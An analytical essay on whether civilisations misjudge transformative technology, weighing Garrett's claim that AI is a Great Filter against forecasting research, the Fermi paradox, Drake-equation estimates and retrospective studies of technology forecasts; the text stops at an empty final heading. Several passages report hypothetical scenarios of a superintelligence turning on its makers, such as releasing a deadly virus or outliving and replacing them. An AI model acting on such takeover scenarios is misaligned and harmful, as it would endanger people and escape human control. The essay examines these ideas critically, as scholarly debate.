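# Whether technological civilisations miscalculate the effects of transformative technology

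## What would it mean for a civilisation to miscalculate?

Societies have to decide what to do about powerful new technologies before they know how those technologies will turn out. Whether they tend to get this wrong in predictable ways is a question for forecasting research and the history of technology. Because it concerns civilisations in general, it has also come up in the search for life beyond Earth. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) expects AI systems to start improving their own design without human help, and he considers it probable that "all technical civilisations will significantly miscalculate the profound effects" of that shift. He was trying to explain the Great Silence, the absence of any detected sign of other technological civilisations. However, Garrett (2026), in *SETI's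 blind spot*, has since suggested that such civilisations may not be scarce, only detectable for a short time.

Garrett offers no measurement to support his claim about miscalculation. His reason is that the pace of technological change has no parallel in the history of science, and he cites three people in support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a BBC lecture, called the eventual arrival of general-purpose AI the biggest event in human history. That statement concerns the size of the event, and according to the notice in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), the lecture treated it as an open question whether fears of AI are well founded. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about what might happen in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014). The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closest to Garrett's point. He told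 the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2017 interview, *Yuval Harari*, that nothing in history prepares people for a world of superintelligent machines without consciousness. But this too is an opinion, and none of the three counted how often people had been wrong.

The claim that "all" civilisations miscalculate is also a strong one. If civilisations err independently, each with probability p, the chance that n of them all err is pⁿ. For a hundred civilisations, this exceeds one half only if p is above 0.993. Garrett's argument can avoid this requirement if the errors share a cause, the speed of AI. It then depends on whether speed really does produce misjudgement, which can be checked only for human civilisation.

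### What the terms cover

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society lives, produces or fights. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adds that the change must be practically irreversible, so that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this test, since removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. It is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Nuclear weapons are not general-purpose, but they meet the test because they permanently changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other. Irreversibility is a large part of why misjudgement matters here, because a society cannot simply withdraw a transformative technology as it could an ordinary product.

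Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. As IEEE's *hyper intelligence* points out, "nearly all" excludes programs that beat people at only a limited set of tasks. A machine that only plays Go therefore does not qualify, however well it plays.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included both in his earlier definition in *Existential Risks*, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow. A permanent worldwide tyranny, or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerged, could be about as bad even though people survived. She also notes an awkward consequence of defining such catastrophes by how things actually turn out. Someone living just after a tyranny took over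 could not be certain that it was permanent, so they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

### Arrival, effects and response

A society miscalculates a technology's effects when they differ from what it expected or prepared for. The difference can arise in three places.

A society can be wrong about when a technology will arrive. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists 1958 and 2016 predictions of self-driving cars among the field's failures.

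A civilisation can be wrong about what a technology will do once it arrives. Klein reminded Harari that a huge share of American workers farmed in 1900 and a tiny share did in 2000. Someone in 1900 who foresaw that machines would cause exactly this decline might have concluded that most of the country would end up without work. They would have been wrong, because other jobs appeared.

A civilisation can also respond badly even when its expectations are sound. Garrett's paper reports that experts, industry and governments already warn that AI needs regulation. But in an article for The Conversation, he argues that governments are reluctant to regulate military AI because it gives them a strategic advantage. If he is right, more warnings would not overcome that reluctance.

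The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a related distinction in 1962 between failures of nerve and failures of imagination. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) applies it to AI. The paper argues that few people in the field now lack nerve, since researchers and users have grown used to thinking that AI can solve almost anything, and that they more often fail to imagine the harm a system might cause. Failures of nerve roughly correspond to misjudging whether a technology will arrive, and failures of imagination to misjudging its effects. Neither covers a society that foresees the harm and does nothing.

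### Scatter and bias

Being wrong often is different from being wrong in one direction. The table shows two invented groups of forecasters, each of whom predicted when five technologies would arrive. The figures give the error in years, with a plus sign if the technology came later than forecast and a minus sign if it came earlier.

| | Errors | Average error | Average size of miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
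| Group A | −12, +9, −4, +10, −3 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Group B | +4, +7, +5, +8, +6 | +6 | 6 |

Group A shows scatter, with errors that fall on both sides and cancel. Group B shows bias, or systematic error, because it expects everything too soon. Group B is still the better guide because its average squared error is lower. That error equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the spread around the average error), which gives 0 + 70 = 70 for Group A and 36 + 2 = 38 for Group B. Bias is also easier to correct once someone has noticed it. Adding six years to each of Group B's dates reduces its average miss to 1.2 years.

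No such correction works for Group A, unless the direction of its errors depends on something one can know beforehand. If its early arrivals were all software and its late ones all machinery, the errors would follow a pattern and would count as systematic despite averaging zero. (Five cases are very few, of course. If each error were equally likely to fall on either side, all five would land on the same side one time in sixteen.)

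A long list of bad forecasts does not by itself support Garrett, because the errors could be scatter rather than bias. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote, separates bias from noise, meaning scatter, and from information, meaning the valid evidence that a forecaster manages to extract. It uses data from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Two of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that noise was a much bigger factor than expected. The tournaments dealt with geopolitics, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of a technology's effects over several decades, but it does make scatter a serious rival explanation.

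Some forecasts do show real bias. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared the dates that AI models predicted for scientific events with the dates on which those events became public. Every model tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months for LLaMA 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Human forecasts of AI have erred in both directions, so the apparent bias depends on which forecasts are selected. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes cycles of optimism in which self-driving cars and household robots proved much harder to develop than many people expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects cases in which forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more.

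### Calibration

Forecasters who give probabilities instead of dates need to be checked for calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

Calibration is desirable, but it is a weak test of expertise. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The first forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the second forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), distinguishes them, with 0 for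 the first and 0.25 for the second.

A society that estimated a 10% chance of disaster from a new technology, and then suffered the disaster, may not have miscalculated. Checking whether its estimates were well calibrated would require comparing many similar forecasts with their outcomes, and there have been few transformative technologies.

### Who is it that miscalculates?

A person can hold an estimate, and an institution such as a ministry can adopt and publish one, but a civilisation has no estimate of its own. The BBC article with Hawking's warning also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time and was betting that it would be a force for good. It is hard to see why either man's view should count as humanity's estimate in 2014.

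One could define a civilisation's estimate as the average of everybody's opinion, but no such average governs what a civilisation does. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues also found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods such as prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes) also reduce bias and extract more information. So if most people's opinions about AI are biased in the same direction, their average will be too.

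The more promising approach is to look at conduct. A town that builds no flood wall is acting as though floods were unlikely, whatever its engineers believe. Laws, budgets and safety rules are likewise a rough sign of what a society is prepared for. But conduct has other causes besides belief. The town may expect a flood but lack the money for a wall, or be waiting for its neighbours to pay. Two countries may both judge correctly that an AI race is dangerous and still race, with bad results, because each expects the other to.

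This case counts as miscalculation in the broad sense, as an error of response, but it is a different problem from ignorance. Better forecasts help a society that does not know what is coming, whereas the two racing countries need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. Garrett's sentence is about effects, but much of his discussion of regulation is about response. He thinks that rules will lag behind the technology, some nations will bend them, and effective regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible" to achieve.

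### What would count for and against the claim

The best evidence for Garrett's claim would be a large set of forecasts about what technologies would do, written down beforehand, with errors that lean one way or follow a pattern. The claim also needs a threshold for "significantly", or any surprise will confirm it. A sensible threshold is whether the society would have acted differently had it known the technology's actual effects.

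Errors that scatter around the right answer, or forecast probabilities that match what happened, would be evidence against the claim that civilisations miscalculate. A history of societies noticing their mistakes and repairing them in time would also weaken the claim, at least as a reason for alarm. If the errors leaned towards too much fear, Garrett would be right that societies miscalculate but wrong about what follows from it.

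Famous blunders are one kind of evidence that misleads even when every fact is correct. The experts who declared flight or spaceflight impossible are memorable because they were wrong, so a collection of such cases is little help in estimating how often experts err.

Forecasts can also look miscalculated because of when they are checked. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When checked before the deadlines, even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low, because an event can be counted as soon as it happens, but a failure to happen can't be counted until the deadline passes. Suppose a hundred inventions each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and twenty have arrived by 2030. Someone who counts only the settled cases in 2030 finds twenty successes out of twenty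 where the forecast was 50%, and may conclude that technology always comes sooner than people think. A forecast of a test score on a fixed date avoids this problem because it can be marked right or wrong on that day.

An early assessment can also underestimate a technology's effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies are often thought to raise productivity only after many complementary inventions have appeared, so a technology that looks disappointing after ten years may not look that way after forty. History contains no examples of the worst errors, those that cause human extinction, because people can only look back on mistakes that humanity survived.

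### Two answers

If the claim is at least partly true, one response is to hedge, which means limiting the loss if another plan or estimate fails. Garrett recommends two hedges. One is regulating AI on Earth, and the other is settling other planets, so that if AI destroyed the people on one world, those on another might survive and learn from it. He is not confident of either. He has doubts about regulation, and he thinks superintelligence could come within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades, possibly centuries.

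The other answer is to press on, because the technology mainly brings gains. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) compares AI with the space race and expects it to extend people's intellectual and creative abilities, much as space exploration opened new frontiers. People who hold this view can accept that societies forecast badly. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, regulators cannot foresee the effects of regulating it either, including any cures and wealth lost to delay.

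Those who prefer to hedge reply that the two mistakes differ in size, because a society can repeal a rule it regrets but cannot come back from extinction. This is a strong reply if the danger is more than negligible and the hedge would work. Waiting to see what happens is not safe either, because of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new, and the technology is hard to control once it is widespread.

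Klein and Harari also disagreed about whether the past is any guide. Klein took the decline of farm work as a reason to expect that people would again find new things to do. Harari thought the precedent would fail. He said that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, but machines are now starting to compete there too, and nobody knows of a third kind of ability to turn to. Klein suggested that people's enjoyment of each other's company could be the third, but Harari expected computers to become better than people at reading emotions.

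## Does the silence of the sky show that civilisations misjudge AI?

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning beings from other planets. The galaxy is old enough that somebody could have reached Earth long ago. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, put the time a civilisation would need to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. Yet astronomers have found no visitors, signals or alien engineering. This absence is called the Great Silence, and its conflict with the expectation of visitors is known as the Fermi paradox.

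The economist Robin Hanson turned the paradox into a question about humanity's own prospects. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) reasoned that if nearby space is dead, any given piece of lifeless matter must have a tiny chance of producing life that spreads and lasts. There must then be a Great Filter between lifeless matter and such life, consisting of one or more steps that almost nothing gets past.

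The filter could be a series of unlikely steps rather than a single barrier. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) works through a version of Hanson's scheme with eleven steps, nine of them biological, and gives each a 1% chance. Multiplying these gives 10⁻²², and the observable universe has roughly 10²² stars, so the expected number of civilisations that go on to colonise their galaxy is about one. One of the eleven steps is avoiding self-destruction, so even if 99% of civilisations destroy themselves, that accounts for only two of the 22 powers of ten.

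The silence's implications for humanity depend on whether the hardest steps are behind it or ahead. If life almost never starts, or almost never becomes complex, then humans have already been lucky and the silence is no reason to fear for their future. If life and intelligence are common, something must stop civilisations at about the human stage or later. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be sterile, because independent life on a neighbouring planet would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a late filter more likely.

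### Garrett's argument

Garrett proposes AI as a late filter. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early on, followed by ASI. He argues that AI advances quickly because it depends largely on data and computing power and may come to improve itself, while limits on energy and materials and the harshness of space slow the development of space travel. ASI therefore arrives while everybody still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill them all. The disaster might be a conflict that AI weapons escalate into nuclear war, or an ASI that regards its makers as a nuisance and releases a deadly virus. Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts 100 to 200 years.

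To see what such short lives would mean for astronomers, he uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy (N) that are emitting radio signals at any one time:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

| Factor | Meaning | Garrett's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R\* | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | R\*, fp and ne together: about 0.1 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | |
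| ne | Planets per system with conditions suitable for life | |
| fl | Share of those planets on which life starts | fl, fi and ft together: about 0.1 |
| fi | Share of living planets that produce intelligence | |
| ft | Share of those that produce an advanced technical civilisation | |
| L | Years for which such a civilisation emits radio signals | 100 to 200 |

The first six factors multiply to 0.01 a year, or one new civilisation per century. The number present at any time, N, is this rate multiplied by L, the number of years each one lasts. In the same way, a café that gets ten customers an hour, each staying half an hour, has about five customers in it. So N ≈ 0.01 L, which gives one civilisation if L is 100 and two if L is 200, and humanity could be one of those counted.

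This fits the silence, but L is an input that Garrett takes from his story about AI. He then checks that the result does not contradict the surveys, a check that many other values also pass. He notes that 0.1 for the three biological and social factors is optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If their product were one in a million, civilisations could last a million years each and N would still be only 0.1, which would explain the silence without AI.

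The surveys are also a weak test of N. Garrett points out that current radio telescopes see so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss a handful of civilisations. If so, finding none doesn't show that there are only a handful. Searches for very large civilisations are more informative. One survey looked for galaxies with the infrared waste heat expected if a civilisation were using much of their starlight, and found no obvious cases. That is evidence against civilisations that grow to the size of a galaxy, but not against small or short-lived ones.

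### Rare life predicts the same silence

Bayes' rule can be used to work out how much the silence supports Garrett's explanation. One multiplies how likely each explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the silence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The numbers in this table are invented, and they favour Garrett by making his explanation as likely beforehand as each of the others.

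| Explanation | Before | Chance of silence if true | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilisations hardly ever arise | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 51% |
| They are common, but AI ends nearly all of them | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 46% |
| They are common and long-lived | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 3% |

The silence nearly eliminates the explanation that civilisations are common and long-lived, but it hardly separates the other two, rare civilisations and AI, whose odds go from 1:1 to 10:9. The AI explanation gains 13 percentage points only because the common, long-lived explanation loses almost all of its share. The final probability of the AI explanation therefore depends almost entirely on what one believed before looking at the sky. Someone who began with 60% on rare civilisations, 5% on AI and 35% on common, long-lived ones would end up with about 7% on AI.

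Causes other than AI could also explain the silence. Wilman and colleagues note that nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change or some combination of these could produce much the same result as Garrett's ASI. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that exponential growth is unsustainable, so civilisations that try to fill the galaxy cannot keep expanding.

A more radical response is that there was never a paradox to explain. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object to using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. Some factors, such as how often life starts, are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The researchers replaced the guesses with probability distributions that represent this uncertainty, and calculated how likely it was that we are alone.

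Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that a galaxy like this one should contain about 1,000 other civilisations and a 50% chance that it should contain about 0.001. The chance of finding the galaxy empty is then about half. But an empty galaxy would astonish someone who looked only at the average of 500, which comes almost entirely from the crowded case.

When Sandberg and colleagues included realistic uncertainty in the Drake equation, they found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, even before taking the silence of the sky into account. The silence should therefore be little surprise. In a popular overview of the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg adds that observing the silence changes the most uncertain estimates the most, and moves them towards rare life and an early filter. The paper concludes that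 the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. AI may still be dangerous, but the case for that has to rest on evidence about AI rather than on the silence.

One argument on the other side starts from the fact that humans exist. *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* relies on the self-indication assumption, under which people should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In a simple example, development has three stages, humanity is at the middle one, and the filter is equally likely to fall before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third. Each stage before the filter has three planets and each stage after it has one. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, three planets are at the middle stage, whereas in each of the other two cases only one is. Weighting the cases by these numbers gives odds of 1:1:3,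 so the chance that the filter is ahead rises from one third to three fifths.

This argument is a serious challenge to the claim that nothing can be inferred from the silence, but its conclusion depends on its assumption. Many people are reluctant to accept a rule that favours crowded universes before considering any astronomical evidence. The argument also applies to late filters in general, so it gives no reason to single out AI.

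Telescopes may eventually provide better evidence than silence. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculate what a large space telescope could learn from about 60 potentially habitable planets. If none showed signs of life, astronomers could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such planets have detectable life. If all 60 had life and a second search found no technology on any of them, astronomers could say with the same confidence that at most 5% of planets with life have detectable technology. The second result would make a late filter more likely. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that the hard step could also be in humanity's recent evolutionary past, for example if animals rarely become intelligent enough to build machines.

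### Where are the machines?

The main objection to Garrett is that if AI regularly destroyed its makers, the galaxy should contain the machines that did it. An ASI able to destroy a civilisation should also be able to build spacecraft, and machines can survive journeys that would kill living things, because they need no air or food and can shut down for thousands of years. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) argues in its commentary on Garrett's paper that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations, but that the activities of their mechanical successors ought to show up in searches.

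Garrett describes a post-biological civilisation of machines as "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and able to spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any civilisation spanning many stars as further evidence of a filter. But Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, describes the filter as whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilisation that is "big and visible". Machines that killed their makers and then filled the galaxy would be big and visible, so by that definition they would have passed the filter.

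Garrett's choice of Drake values makes the difficulty worse. One new civilisation per century comes to ten million over the past billion years, if the rate held steady. Suppose each had the same small, independent chance of leaving behind machines that spread where astronomers would notice them. That chance must be below about one in 14 million for it to be more likely than not that none did. Under the pessimistic biological assumptions used earlier, only a hundred civilisations would have arisen in that time, and the chance could be as high as about one in 145. If life is rare, AI need not destroy civilisations as reliably to account for the silence, but the rarity of life would already explain part of it.

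One reply is that the machines don't spread into space. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested that machine intelligence would not evolve by natural selection and so need not be aggressive or expansionist. The earth scientist Craig Walton disagrees in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. He argues that AI that copies itself will vary, and some variants will leave more copies than others, which is all natural selection requires. An AI that tried to keep its copies identical would find this harder the further it spread, because messages between stars can't travel faster than light. Walton also finds it odd that an AI aggressive enough to exterminate its makers would then lose all interest in expanding.

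An AI can kill without being aggressive, which weakens this last point. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines never become conscious, remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. Such a tool could still help its users destroy themselves, but it would be quite unlike the ASI in Garrett's paper, which acts on its own and does not need its makers. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov has proposed a scenario closer to Garrett's, in which AI helps to govern a civilisation and rejects galactic expansion as a project driven by prestige and romance. This would explain the silence only if every such AI made the same decision, because one that chose to expand long enough ago could have filled the galaxy.

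Another reply is that the machines have spread, but quietly. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June preprint, the independent researcher Ivliev (2026) imagines small probes that carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material to other stars as a backup. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light years. Expansion of this kind would produce no waste heat detectable from Earth.

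Although quiet expansion seems to offer the defence Garrett's argument needs, Ivliev draws a different conclusion from it. Over billions of years, even sparse probes should have left something in or near the Solar System, and nobody has found any clear trace. He infers that probably no old civilisation within reach of the Sun ever developed self-extending industry in space. That inference is shaky because, as he acknowledges, few people have searched for small artefacts, and an inactive probe on an asteroid would be very easy to miss. If the probes are there unnoticed, the sky isn't empty, and its silence doesn't show how their makers fared.

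The reply that best fits Garrett's paper is that makers and machines are destroyed together. His conclusion mentions events that destroy both the biological civilisation and the post-biological one, and a nuclear war started by AI weapons might do this. Walton thinks it would be contrived for machines always to kill their makers and then destroy themselves before leaving the planet, and finds a single event that destroys both more reasonable. Wilman and colleagues consider it more speculative whether an ASI would endanger itself as well as its makers, and call the implications of Garrett's idea for the Great Filter "less clear-cut" than its warning to humanity. A war can happen before the machines are able to survive without people, but the catastrophe then comes from weapons and fallible early AI and has little to do with superintelligence.

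All of these replies are possible, but no independent evidence supports any of them. They lower the 0.90 in the earlier table. If there is a 70% chance that murderous machines would have been noticed by now, the figure should be 0.30. The probability of the AI explanation then falls from 46% to 22%, and that of rare life rises to 74%.

### A filter that leaves nothing behind

Biotechnology escapes this objection, since an engineered virus that kills everybody builds no spacecraft afterwards. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, presents a model with two quantities. E is the number of people or groups able to end their civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is

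C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

In this model, a civilisation survives a year only if all E actors refrain, which has probability (1 − P)^E, so it survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). Half of civilisations have gone when C(y) = 0.5. For small P, this happens at y ≈ 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 is the rounded natural logarithm of 2.

If a million people could each destroy their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, then E × P = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.001, a risk of about 0.1% a year. Half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 700 years. After 56,000 years, a very short time for a galaxy, only about one in 10²⁴ would be left. Sotos considers a million conceivable because curing genetic disease takes much the same skills as causing it. He found more than 1.5 million names on papers about genetic techniques published over an eight-year period,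 almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He acknowledges that far fewer people could engineer a dangerous organism today.

The model assumes that E and P never change, that the actors decide independently, and that the first attempt always succeeds. The first assumption matters most. If E grows by 2% a year, the 700 years shrink to about 135. If better defences instead reduce the yearly risk by 2% each year, the risks add up to only 0.001/0.02 = 0.05 over all future time, and about 95% of civilisations never die this way. The same starting danger can thus produce a nearly perfect filter or hardly any filter, depending on whether defence improves faster than attack.

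Attacks may not be independent, and the correlation could be positive or negative. A world war might tempt thousands of people to attack in the same year, while a failed attack might frighten a society into controlling the technology. The model leaves out such near misses and anything a society might learn from them.

Another problem with using the model as a Great Filter is that it gives every civilisation the same E and P. If just one in a million found a complete defence or gave up the technology, one in a million would survive, which is far more than one in 10²⁴. Sotos argues that everyone would want biotechnology for its medical benefits. That makes a civilisation less likely to give it up entirely, but it doesn't show that every species would handle it equally badly.

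### A late filter without misjudgement

Even if astronomers established that technical civilisations are common and that AI ends nearly all of them, it wouldn't follow that those civilisations had misjudged AI. They might have raced to build it despite knowing the danger, like the two countries in the earlier example.

Suppose a planet has ten such rivals. Each correctly estimates that its own ASI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and each builds one anyway. If the risks are independent, the planet's chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, although nobody's estimate was wrong. An astronomer on another planet could not tell such a disaster from one caused by the miscalculation of effects that Garrett considers probable.

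Garrett's argument has some merit. A filter has to stop almost every civilisation, and a 40% chance of disaster would leave most of them intact. If building ASI meant nearly certain death and all the rival powers knew it, none of them would gain by winning the race, and even enemies would have a reason to stop. So if one large danger destroys nearly every civilisation, most of them probably underestimated it.

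But small risks can also add up to near-certain death. A civilisation that knowingly accepts a 1% risk of dying each year has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. The civilisations in Sotos's model die this way. His P includes folly and bad design, but also greed, hatred and mental illness, and a society could understand all of these and still keep the technology because it cures the sick. Dougan's own candidate for the filter is depopulation, in which people have fewer children for sensible private reasons until the species dies out. His forecast depends on fertility staying low for centuries, and nobody can know whether it will. If he is right, though, people would have birth statistics showing the decline throughout.

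We would also learn nothing from a quiet galaxy about whether civilisations overestimate the dangers of AI. A civilisation could greatly overestimate them, ban AI along with every machine that might travel between the stars, and live on unnoticed for a million years.

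## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

Old forecasts are better evidence of misjudgement than our failure to detect other civilisations, because people wrote the forecasts down and others later checked them. One of the best-known sets is a list of 100 technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who thought each very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate each one.

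*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how judges marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, which is fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, it would fail with an average of about 2.4, although most of the panel thought it had come true.

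About 45% of the forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computers and communication, so it must have been below 45% across the other eight fields combined. The panel's highest-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Its lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they gave each item a probability above 83%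 and should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, under which they were still overconfident, but less so.

All the errors are overestimates, but a list of this kind can hardly show underestimates, because an innovation that arrived decades early still counts as a success and one that the authors never thought of is not counted.

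*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better result. Expert assessors gave forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment that would exist by 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. If the assessors could give partial credit, fewer than 76% of the forecasts may have been fully correct. Ten forecasts that are each three-quarters right, for example, would average 0.75 even though none is fully correct. Accuracy depended heavily on whether a technology mainly handled information or mainly had physical effects. Kott and Perconti concluded that such forecasts could help to manage investment in long-term research. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which gave them an interest in that conclusion, so an independent check would be useful.

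### Too early as often as too late

Only forecasts with dates can show whether people expect technology too soon. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, drew on a project covering 300 dated forecasts. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most, but they could not explain why from their data. They found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take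 as to underestimate it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could verify 435. Only 128 were about technology, and the rest concerned population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

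Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 has a period of ten years and a margin of three, so it succeeds if the event occurs between 1997 and 2003. If the event occurs in 2004, that forecast fails, but a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 succeeds, because its period is 30 years and its margin is nine.

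By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or about 35%. Among technology forecasts alone, 37% succeeded. To test whether this was better than guessing, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. The window for a ten-year forecast covers seven calendar years, so a random guess succeeds with probability 7/59, or 12%. Averaged over forecasts of every length from one year to 36, the probability is 21%. The next table compares the results of her formula for three forecast lengths with the success rates she found.

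| Length of forecast | Margin | Chance of success by guessing | Success rate in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | ±3 years | 12% | 34% (10-year forecasts) |
| 15 years | ±4.5 years | 17% | 33% (11 to 20 years) |
| 30 years | ±9 years | 32% | 36% (over 20 years) |

Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. That is true of the success rates, but longer forecasts were allowed a larger error. The ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guessing would, while a 30-year forecast would hardly do better than guessing. This result fits Fye and colleagues' finding about short horizons better than Mullins's conclusion does. The comparison with guessing is rough because real events are not equally likely in every year, and Muehlhauser does not find the guessing model convincing.

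The study also concludes that every method does better than guessing, but its results don't support this. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, but those based on expert judgement succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Mullins's test did not show that the experts were worse than guessing, and she took this to mean that they were better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts also came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

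The forecast dates in Mullins's study, like those in the earlier one, missed in both directions. Her tables give an average miss of about six years. If late arrivals count as positive and early ones as negative, the average error is about minus one year, so events came slightly sooner than forecasters expected. The squared bias is about 1 and the variance about 70, so the errors are mostly scatter, much like those of the invented Group A earlier. This counts against any simple rule that technology always takes longer than people think, or always arrives sooner.

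However, an error in timing can be measured only for an event that has happened. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for her statistical analysis, 236 had a known date for the event. Most of the other 187 presumably described things that came late or never came, and the average excludes all of them. If 90 of them eventually happened, 20 years late on average, the average error would change from one year early to almost five years late. The balance between early and late therefore holds for events that happened, but may not hold for all forecasts. Fye and colleagues' result probably has the same limit. The two studies are also not independent, because Mullins worked on both and modelled the second on the first.

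### Amara's law

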